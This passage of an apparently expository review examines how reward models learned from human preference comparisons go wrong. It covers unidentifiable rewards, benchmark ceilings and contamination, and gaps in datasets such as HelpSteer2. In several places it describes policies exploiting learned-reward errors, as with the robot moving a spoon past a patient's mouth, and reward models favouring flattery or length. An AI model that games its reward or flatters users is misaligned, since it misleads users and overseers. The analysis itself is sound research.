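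Comparisons also don't show why people chose as they did. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward multiplied by the labeller's attention, plus a default that doesn't depend on the rewards. For any rewards and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the observed win rates exactly. The estimate b = 0.41 could therefore mean that labellers value length, or that they tend to pick the longer answer when they haven't read closely. In the second case, a developer who wants the chatbot to give people what they would choose on reflection should set b to zero. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same sort can show which case applies, but giving some labellers more time to read could provide evidence.

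### What unlimited comparisons would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much about the reward would remain undetermined even with unlimited comparisons. They consider an agent that collects a reward at each step, and labellers who compare its runs by total reward, with later rewards counting for less. For each type of data, the researchers describe every change to the reward that would leave the data unchanged.

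| What labellers compare | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All partial runs, with Bradley–Terry choices | Only rewards for steps that can't occur |
| Complete runs from the start, with Bradley–Terry choices | Rewards for steps the agent can't reach, and changes that shift every run's total by the same constant |
| All partial runs, without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments almost everything except their order |

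The first row leaves so little undetermined because it includes comparisons between a single step and doing nothing, which has a known total reward of zero. In the second row, labellers may compare runs with different starting points, so the same constant applies to all of them. In ordinary preference data, labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts.

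Labellers who never err reveal less than those who sometimes do, because under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate shows how far apart two rewards are. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. The gamble is better, with an average of 1.5. If the top reward is 1.5 instead of 3, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but the gamble averages 0.75 and the certain reward is better. Error-free labels on the three outcomes are the same in both cases, so they can't show which choice is better.

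Differences between rewards that fit the same comparisons are harmless if all those rewards lead to the same best policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true for Bradley–Terry comparisons as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes so that the agent can reach new situations, comparisons of complete runs from the old environment don't constrain the rewards in those situations at all.

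These results assume infinite data, with every pair compared many times, and labellers who choose exactly as the algorithm assumes. No preference dataset meets those conditions, and the researchers leave finite datasets to future work. Still, their theorems imply that harmful disagreements come mainly from comparisons that nobody made, or from a wrong model of how people choose, rather than from the use of comparisons as such.

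### Low error and a bad policy

A reward model with very low average error can still produce a bad policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, the amount by which the resulting policy falls short of the best one. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

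For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every response exactly except for one worthless kind, which makes up one response in 10,000 and gets the maximum score of 1. The model's average error is 0.0001, but a policy that maximises its score will produce only worthless responses. Moving the policy that far takes log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, of KL divergence, which is less than Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation policies moved. To rule this out by average error alone, the error would have to be smaller than the frequency of the rarest response the policy might adopt, and any particular long text is extremely rare.

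Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed the problem in simulated robots (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*). For each of three tasks, they computed preference labels from a known true reward, trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, and trained one policy with the learned reward and another with the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
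|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward also scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the problem was the reward. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training runs. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance along that line instead of a smaller gap between the spoon and the mouth, so it gave the highest scores to moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the first task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

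*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion. It compares the mistake to that of agents in a video game where the coin was always on the right, so they learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

The count of 52,326 comparisons makes Tien and colleagues' dataset look larger than it is, since 324 runs yield exactly that many pairs. Their reward models were also small networks without pretraining, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about what makes an answer correct. We therefore can't infer much about chatbots from the size of these failures. But the cause is the same as in the example of correctness and length, and the labels here contained no human error that could explain the failures.

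### When the scores depend on which answers competed

So far, we have assumed that the Bradley–Terry model is true and the data is incomplete. If the model is false, two developers can collect unlimited data from the same labellers and still get different rankings. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that the best-fitting scores then depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons.

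One of their examples has three equally large groups of people. The first ranks three answers in the order C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of all people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit instead reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers in the sample.

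If all three answers appear equally often, each wins half the time and they get equal scores. But if half of the sampled answers are B and a quarter each are A and C, A wins 54% of the time because it is often compared with B, which it usually beats. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.17 for A, 0 for B and −0.17 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. If half of the sampled answers are C instead, B comes first. Collecting comparisons from a new chatbot can therefore change the ranking of old answers even if nobody's preferences have changed.

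The error doesn't always affect every answer. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that if most pairs compare the same two of three responses, the scores for those two may be accurate and only the third score wrong. Munos and colleagues recommend a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. This model can represent the cycle, and in principle its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears. It must still extrapolate to kinds of answers missing from its training data.

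### Too few data or the wrong kind

You can usually tell when a dataset is too small, because the reward model does better on its training pairs than on new ones, and reward models trained on different random halves of the data disagree. Both gaps narrow as the dataset grows. In the correctness example, the standard error of a + b falls from about 1.05 with ten of the original pairs to 0.11 with a thousand.

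Data of the wrong kind may produce none of these signs, because the test pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. Suppose 0.5% of test pairs compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and the rest are of the original kind. The reward model that scores only correctness is right on 89.95% of the whole test, and the one that scores only length is right on 89.65%. Few developers would act on a difference of 0.3 points. On fifty pairs of only the rare kind, the first model would match about 40 labels and the second about 10.

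Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

Comparing several reward models trained on the same comparisons can reveal some of what the data leaves unspecified. If the models start from different random weights, they may disagree about whether a short correct answer is better than a long wrong one, which shows that the data doesn't settle the question. But if they all share a base model that represents length strongly, they may all reward length and so agree even though the data doesn't settle it.

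More varied comparisons don't always solve the problem either. In the itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried adding data, enlarging the reward model, using error-free labels and removing irrelevant inputs, but the robot still failed. Performance improved sharply only when they gave the reward model an extra input that recorded whether the robot had actually scratched the itch. The other inputs already contained enough information to determine this, but the reward model had not learned to combine them.

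## Which behaviours do small datasets leave open, and what fills the gap?

HelpSteer2 lacks many kinds of comparison, even though it was built carefully. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts because they didn't expect their US-based annotators to know other languages, and prompts containing code because the annotators had no expertise in it. They told annotators to skip anything with personal information and to flag unsafe content, such as illegal activities. The prompts are also short, averaging 712 characters, compared with 2,491 in the first HelpSteer, which used office tasks with documents attached. Only about 29% of HelpSteer2's prompts continue an earlier conversation.

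Yet both reward models trained on this data scored above 90 on RewardBench's safety and reasoning categories. The larger one, with 340B parameters, scored 91.5 on safety and 93.7 on reasoning. Wang and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that training on factual correctness carries over to reasoning, as mentioned earlier, and that helpful answers also tend to be safe. The comparisons contain so little about code or danger that most of the relevant knowledge must have come from the base model.

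### Testing the base-model explanation

The base model can't supply these judgements by itself. In the earlier comparison of four datasets used to train Llama 3 70B, the scores for safety and reasoning differed even more than the overall scores:

| Training data | Safety (2024) | Reasoning (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 81.2 | 65.6 |
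| The first HelpSteer | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| None (Meta's chat version acts as a judge) | 69.2 | 78.5 |

When trained on the first HelpSteer, the model did little better than guessing in both categories. HH-RLHF has many comparisons about harmlessness, but the model trained on it still did worse on safety than the one trained on HelpSteer2. The base model therefore supplies an ability that the labels may or may not bring out.

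The base model's contribution also has limits. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. The 340B HelpSteer2 model preferred the correct answer 59.8% of the time in mathematics and 59.4% in programming, where random guessing would score 50%. It scored much higher on safety, at 87.5%.

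A newer base model can raise these scores without new labels. In late 2024, Nvidia's best reward model, built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the HelpSteer2 ratings and preferences, scored 64.3 on RM-Bench's mathematics problems. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained Llama 3.3 on the HelpSteer2 preferences and got 74.1. The training method also changed, so the new base model may not account for the whole gain.

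### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model also inherits preferences from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. The models scored possible answers to 54 variants of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. The answers came from a list that psychologists use to distinguish two kinds of value, agency (individual goals such as success and freedom) and communion (relationships, such as love and family).

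Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about communion lower. The order reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to variations of "Freedom" (Llama) and "Love" (Gemma). Ordinary preference datasets contain little evidence about which of these answers is better, so the ranking depends on the base model.

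The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. Under the KL-penalised objective, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β). One can turn this around and ask which reward would have changed Gemma into Llama:

r(x, y) = β · log(P_Llama(y | x) / P_Gemma(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

On its own, this formula gives extreme values to junk words that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. With this weighting, "Freedom" ranked first of more than 85,000 possible tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

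Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings to find out how much preference data it takes to close the gap between the two. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's earlier dataset, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, about ten times as many as HelpSteer2 has, to bring the two models close together.

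Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs, the largest data size, didn't close the gap between Qwen and the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

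These thresholds apply to small models and one-word answers. Christian and colleagues also trained with low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added weights and so might leave more of the base model intact than full training would. They didn't train chatbots with the resulting reward models, so it is uncertain how much of the difference would reach users. But the base model's influence could enter twice, since the KL penalty also keeps the chatbot close to its own starting model. If the chatbot and the reward model share a base model, both will be biased in the same direction.

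### Substance and style

Length and formatting are the best-studied features that preference data fails to separate from quality. An example from RM-Bench shows how little correctness can affect a reward model's score. An 8B reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly explained that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the drop caused by the mistake.

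Wang and colleagues at Alibaba observed how such a bias develops while training WorldPM on forum votes. Very early in training, the model agreed with voters on 82% of the test pairs where they had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Voters also preferred longer answers overall, but the model's choices followed length more closely than theirs did.

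As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same. Accuracy on the second group rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. The model learned the common pattern almost at once and the exceptions gradually over the rest of training. A small sample of such votes would therefore teach a reward model to favour length but teach it little about when length is a fault.

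Better labels can weaken the link between verbosity and helpfulness ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.26 in the first HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2, where the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. HelpSteer2's separate verbosity rating was also meant to help. But when Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted the 340B model's correctness scores against its verbosity scores, right and wrong answers were clearly separated only for safety. They overlapped heavily in mathematics and programming, so even a separate correctness score often failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

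RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers regardless of their style. Each question has one correct and one incorrect answer in each of three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and bold text. The hard split contains the comparisons in which the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. The first release of Skywork's 2024 8B model preferred the right answer in only 28.4% of hard mathematics comparisons and 30.7% of hard programming ones, whereas picking at random would average 50%.

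The table below gives hard-split scores from Liu and colleagues at Skywork and from *HelpSteer3-Preference*. All base models are instruction-tuned. The HelpSteer dataset sizes include ties, which the HelpSteer team left out of training.

| Training data | Pairs | Base model | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2024 | about 80,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5 |
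| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | Qwen3 8B | 70.1 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | about 9,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 64.5 |
| HelpSteer3, code only | about 9,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2 |
| HelpSteer3, all English parts | about 32,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 71.1 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages only | about 8,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | about 40,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | 71.9 |

The score rises by 37 points between the first two rows with the same base model, which is strong evidence for using more data. But the 26 million pairs were also much better checked, so the gain may not come from size alone. The same pairs gave a score 16 points lower with Qwen3 as the base model. The HelpSteer3 rows show that composition can matter more than size. Training on about 8,000 comparisons in languages other than English gave a score of 80.0 on an English test, and adding 32,000 English comparisons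 lowered it to 71.9.

The difference comes mostly from how the reward models score longer answers. When both answers were concise, the English and multilingual models were right 84.6% and 84.7% of the time. When the wrong answer was made longer, the English model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual one only to 78.3%.

However, ignoring style can make a reward model less accurate when the right answer is also the more elaborate one. On the easy split, which contains these pairs, the multilingual model scored 86.5 and the English model 92.1. Training with the English model also produced a much better chatbot. It scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 69.8 after training with the multilingual model and 62.4 before training with either. The AI judge may favour style, but users may also want some of the detail and structure that the multilingual model scores too low. A dataset needs enough pairs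 where the better answer is more elaborate, and enough where it is plainer, to show how much style should count.

### When to refuse

Small datasets seem to leave little doubt about flagrantly dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba tested their reward models on the two halves of RM-Bench's safety section. One half has harmful prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and the better response is a refusal. The other has harmless prompts that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the better response is an answer. These are the scores after adjusting for length and formatting:

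| Training data | 7B: refuses when it should | 7B: answers when it should | 72B: refuses when it should | 72B: answers when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 99.65 | 90.45 | 99.65 | 95.54 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 98.94 | 96.50 | 98.59 | 98.41 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 98.59 | 92.99 | 96.83 | 98.41 |

The smallest dataset, which wasn't designed to teach safety, did best at recognising when to refuse and worst at recognising when to answer. Part of the near-perfect refusal score may come from how the test was built. GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored 8B model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model that generally preferred GPT-4o's writing would also choose the refusals.

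Less obvious cases are much less settled. The same reward models did far worse on the harmlessness test discussed earlier. Correcting 572 labels in WildReward made its reward model prefer justified refusals far more often and helpful answers to harmless requests less often. The base model may detect that a request is risky, but it can't determine how much risk this developer accepts for the sake of being useful. That is a policy decision, and conveying it requires comparisons near the boundary between answering and refusing.

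Adding a direct signal can help when the comparisons are noisy. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF and measured how well their scores separated preferred from rejected responses, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. From the text alone, no model reached 0.74. With four extra inputs (length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether the response is a refusal), the best reached 0.84. All four can be computed from the text the models already had, so the models had failed to extract useful information from it. The gain is for all four inputs combined, so it doesn't show how much the refusal signal contributed.

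### Other languages

Reward models trained mainly on English work in other languages, but less well. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested 25 models. Conventional reward models lost more than 8% on average compared with English, and the worst lost more than 13%. Language models used as judges lost only 3% on average. One 8B reward model scored 79.8 in Spanish and 64.0 in Hebrew. Compared with English, it lost 21 points on ordinary chat but only 3 on safety.

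*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English comparisons generally did better than those trained in another language, even when tested in that other language. It used two 3B base models, with 86,000 English pairs and machine translations of them into four other languages. In Chinese, the advantage of English training exceeded 27%. Training in English also best preserved the variety of the base model's internal representations. This fits the idea that the base model already connects the languages and that the preference data can damage those connections. Poor translations may also have contributed by making the non-English training data worse.

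Newer reward models have improved in this respect. *CroCo* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beats the models that Gureja and colleagues tested. But a translated benchmark only tests whether a reward model makes the same judgement when an English question is translated into Korean. It can't show whether Korean users would have judged the answers differently. Neither the base model's knowledge of Korean nor more English comparisons would settle that.

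Some preferences, such as wanting a reply in the language of the question, don't arise in an English-only dataset. Annotators for HelpSteer3 were instructed to penalise answers in the wrong language. Its multilingual part has about 8,000 samples in 13 languages. Chinese has the largest share of the prompts, at 30%, and Indonesian the smallest, at 2%, or roughly 170 samples.

### Code and exact instructions

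HelpSteer3 also added the programming prompts that HelpSteer2 had excluded. People with work experience in software engineering compared the answers to 8,857 of them. Training on these comparisons alone did little to fill the gap. The resulting reward model scored 65.5 on RM-Bench's programming section, against 63.7 for the same base model trained on HelpSteer2 preferences, and both scored 54.8 on the coding part of JudgeBench, which also tests correctness. Training on 4,918 science and mathematics comparisons gave higher scores on both tests, 68.5 on RM-Bench and 66.7 on JudgeBench.

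Wang and colleagues at Nvidia suggest that the reward model learned something other than correctness from the code annotations. Under the guidelines, annotators judged whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, whereas both tests measure only whether it works. The new labels therefore filled a gap in HelpSteer2 that these tests don't measure. Running the code is a more direct way to label correctness.

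Precise instructions, such as a word limit or a required format, are another weak point. WorldPM's comparison includes pairs in which one response follows such an instruction and the other doesn't. The 7B reward models scored 58.8 with HelpSteer2, 57.4 with UltraFeedback and 62.1 with RLHFlow, so RLHFlow's score was only about three points higher than HelpSteer2's, with a hundred times as many pairs. The 72B models did only slightly better, at 59.2, 60.6 and 64.3. Skywork's 26 million curated pairs raised its 8B model's score on a similar section of RewardBench 2 from 42.5 to 66.2, but the same pairs gave only 49.1 with Qwen3 as the base model.

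A likely reason is that most comparisons provide little information about whether an answer followed exact instructions. If the user asked for at most 100 words and one answer has 104, the two answers will usually differ in many other ways that matter more to annotators. A program can count the words without error, so there is little reason to rely on comparisons for this kind of instruction.

### Whose preferences the labels record

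Several of the gaps so far concern questions with a right answer. On other questions, people want different things, so the result depends on which people a developer asks. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and noted that it is unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective matters.

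Asking more people is only part of the solution, because the usual methods of improving labels also remove minority views. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A and 10% prefer B. With one label per pair, B wins 10% of comparisons, and the best-fitting gap between their reward scores is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. With a majority vote of three random annotators, B wins only 2.8% of the time, and the gap grows to 3.55. Random errors at a rate of 10% would give the same numbers, so voting filters out unusual preferences just as it filters out mistakes. The reward model then predicts that A will be preferred 97.2% of the time, although only 90% of people prefer it.

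Like HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 drops samples on which annotators differ widely. Its team explains that wide disagreement suggests either an overly subjective task or an oversight by annotators. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3, a much broader group than HelpSteer2's, but the filter removes many of the cases where that breadth would have mattered.

The company that manages the annotators may also affect the labels. Scale AI managed the three English parts of HelpSteer3, where most judgements rated one response as clearly better. Another company, Translated, managed the multilingual part, where judgements clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. The two groups labelled different prompts, so these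 explanations can't be separated from each other or from a difference between cultures.

Evidence on disagreement between groups of annotators is thin. HelpSteer3 reports agreement by type of task, with 0.857 for the multilingual part and about 0.89 for the others after filtering. These figures don't show whether, for example, older and younger annotators wanted different answers. A base model can't fill this gap neutrally, since Llama, Gemma and Qwen favour different values.

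### Flattery and long tasks

There is even less evidence about flattery, meaning answers that please users by agreeing with or praising them. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench have no category devoted to it, so a reward model could score well on all three and still favour flattering answers.

A reward model can learn about flattery from comparisons only if it sees prompts in which users reveal an opinion or show their own work, each with one answer that humours them and one that doesn't. It also matters whether the person judging the answers is the one being flattered. HelpSteer2's annotators rated answers to other people's prompts, so the flattery wasn't aimed at them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, as do the users whose reactions WildReward turns into labels. Labels from these users may reward flattery more, but confirming that would take a direct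 comparison.

These datasets contain almost no long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, running commands and editing files. HelpSteer3 limits the conversation before each answer to 2,000 words, and the answers average about 1,700 characters. Skywork trained its reward models on at most 16,000 tokens at a time. The record of an agent's work can be far longer, and the decisive mistake may be a single command in the middle, so annotators would have to read the whole record to find it. The scores in this section are not evidence that a reward model that judges short answers well can also judge such records.

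### How often a rare behaviour turns up

Collecting more ordinary prompts will eventually bring in some of the missing cases, but it is slow. If a behaviour is relevant to a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts include none of them is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, one such prompt is expected, but there is a 37% chance of getting none. To have a 95% chance of at least one, a developer needs

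n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

which is about 30,000.

A reward model learns very little from a single comparison, especially since the label may be wrong. In the earlier example of correct and long answers, even fifty comparisons left considerable uncertainty about how much labellers cared about length. The last column of the table therefore gives the number of random pairs that would contain fifty relevant ones on average.

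| How often the behaviour is relevant | Expected in 10,000 pairs | Chance of none in 10,000 | Pairs for a 95% chance of at least one | Pairs for fifty on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically zero | 300 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 30,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 300,000 | 5,000,000 |

These figures are optimistic, because a relevant pair helps only if its two responses differ in the behaviour. If both refuse a dangerous request, the reward model can learn from the label which refusal is better, but not whether to refuse. If only one in five relevant pairs differs in this way, every number in the last two columns becomes five times as large.

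HelpSteer2 drew its prompts evenly from about 1,000 topics, so each topic has roughly ten prompts, however rare it is among users. This helps with unusual subjects, such as a little-known hobby, if they form their own topic. It helps much less with behaviours that occur across many subjects, such as flattery, since a user can ask for praise of a poem, a business plan or a proof.

At 50 cents a label, finding fifty examples of a 1-in-10,000 behaviour by labelling random pairs would cost about $250,000. Labelling fifty pairs written to show that behaviour would cost $25, plus the work of writing them, but a developer can write them only if they already know which behaviour to look for.

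## Why can a high benchmark score mislead?

Behaviours that are rare in training data are usually rare in tests too. If RewardBench's 2,985 items were random prompts, a behaviour relevant to one prompt in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of not appearing at all. If it didn't appear, a reward model could handle it well or badly and still get the same score. Even for behaviours that a benchmark covers, scores are hard to interpret because every test has a ceiling.

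### Easy items and noisy labels

Suppose 90% of a test's items are so easy that every serious reward model gets them right. A model that gets half of the remaining items right scores 95% overall, and one that gets 80% of them right scores 98%. A 30-point difference on the hard items is therefore only a three-point difference in the overall score.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a hidden gap between current AI judges. JEV is a commercial judge that gives verdicts without written reasoning, at less than half a percent of the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It came within three points of GPT-6 on RewardBench pairs but trailed by 12 points on JudgeBench, which tests expert knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. On the items that 13 other judges all got right, JEV was right 99.8% of the time, so those items barely help tell judges apart. Labeling mistakes in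 the benchmark could also have produced the gap, so the researchers had people check disputed labels without knowing which judge had given which verdict. Of 69 disputed JudgeBench items, the checkers agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one.

Noisy test labels limit the score of even a perfect reward model. If people vote with the majority 75% of the time, the ceiling is 75%. Noise also shrinks the differences between models' scores. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, a model with true accuracy p scores 0.25 + 0.5p, so true accuracies of 80% and 90% appear as 65% and 70%.

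In real data, people disagree more on some pairs than on others, which makes this worse. Suppose 95% of people agree on half of the pairs and only 55% on the other half. The ceiling is still 75%, but a model that gets every clear pair right and guesses on every contested one scores 72.5%, only 2.5 points below a model that picks the majority answer on every pair.

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a test has reached its noise ceiling. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general language models on votes from Chatbot Arena, and all of them agreed with the voters between 60% and 70% of the time. A 4B model scored 60.4% and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 64.7%. Skywork's best 8B reward models, however, have agreed with Arena voters more than 77% of the time. Much of the disagreement that made the language models' scores look like a noise ceiling therefore probably came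 from a consistent taste among voters that those models didn't share.

### How much of a score is chance

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the test. For a model with accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). RewardBench 2 has only 160 items on following precise instructions. The INF-ORM reward model and Claude Opus 4 both scored 41.9% on them, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval from 34.2% to 49.5%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 leading models, and 14 of them scored within that interval.

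When two models take the same test, the standard error of the gap between their scores depends on how many items only one of them gets right. For two models with similar scores, if that is 30% of the 160 items, the standard error is √(0.3/160), or 4.3 percentage points. If it is 10%, the standard error is 2.5 points.

The overall RewardBench 2 score is an unweighted average of six section scores, so small sections add a lot of noise. For INF-ORM, the standard error of the overall score is about 1.1 points, if we treat all six sections as ordinary accuracies. The models in eighth and fifteenth place were only 1.4 points apart.

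Choosing the top model on a leaderboard adds an upward bias. If 20 reward models are equally good and each score has an independent random error of half a point, the highest score will on average be almost a full point above the models' true level.

### RewardBench near the top of its scale

The 2024 paper that introduced *RewardBench* describes pairs of answers in which the worse one has a subtle but checkable flaw, such as a bug or a false fact. There was little competition among models at first. Three of the first five leaders listed in the announcement by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) were chat models trained with DPO rather than dedicated reward models. Within a year, the best models scored above 94.

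Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. Across the full range, models that did better on one benchmark tended to do better on the others. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the other benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. The table shows some of their figures, and its last column averages scores on RewardBench 2, RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two parts of PPE, one testing agreement with Arena voters and the other testing recognition of correct answers.

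| Model | RewardBench | Average of six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 84.2 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 63.5 |
| Skywork's 2024 model, 8B | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| Skywork's 2024 model, 27B | 94.3 | 67.4 |
| LDL-Reward, 27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |

Skywork had an interest in showing that RewardBench undervalued its new models, but the two general-purpose judges from other companies show the same pattern. Skywork's 27B model from 2024 is another example. It scored 94.3 on RewardBench but only 42.1 on the hard style comparisons in RM-Bench, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

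Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 directly or indirectly used the same base model or had very similar training data, so the 20 high scores represent far fewer than 20 independent successes. LDL-Reward, for example, starts from the same Gemma model as Skywork's 27B model, and it gained 0.7 points on RewardBench but lost 0.4 on the other tests. Liu and colleagues found that none of the Gemma variants with a modified training loss beat the original on average.

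### Test prompts in the training data

Some of the training data also overlapped with the test. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) reached first place on RewardBench with only 80,000 preference pairs. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert searched the training prompts for runs of at least seven words that also appeared in RewardBench prompts. His counts total 673 matches, equal to 23% of the number of items in the benchmark, and 530 of the matches are in mathematics and programming. Some matches are long passages, but others may be little more than stock phrases.

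Lambert considers the overlap unintentional. He traced it to Magpie, a method in which a language model receives an empty chat template and writes the user's prompt. Llama 3.1 405B had written these prompts, and Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained it on some of the same texts. A developer who generates new prompts with another company's model can therefore contaminate a dataset without downloading the benchmark.

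It is unclear how much the overlap raised Skywork's scores, because a shared prompt doesn't mean the answers and labels were the same. The overlap seems to have made little difference to the models' general ability. On RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts, the original 27B model scored 75.8 and the version trained on cleaned data scored 75.3. The 8B versions scored 73.1 and 71.8.

Word matching can't detect a paraphrased question, so *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* uses a different check. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times, for example "KKKKK". Because this instruction has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, removing it and the repeated letters should make little difference to a reward model that recognises correct answers.

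| Skywork reward model (8B) | Original score | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first version | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024, cleaned data | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |
| V2, built on Qwen3 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| V2, built on Llama 3.1 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, built on Llama 3.1, with reversed labels added | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |

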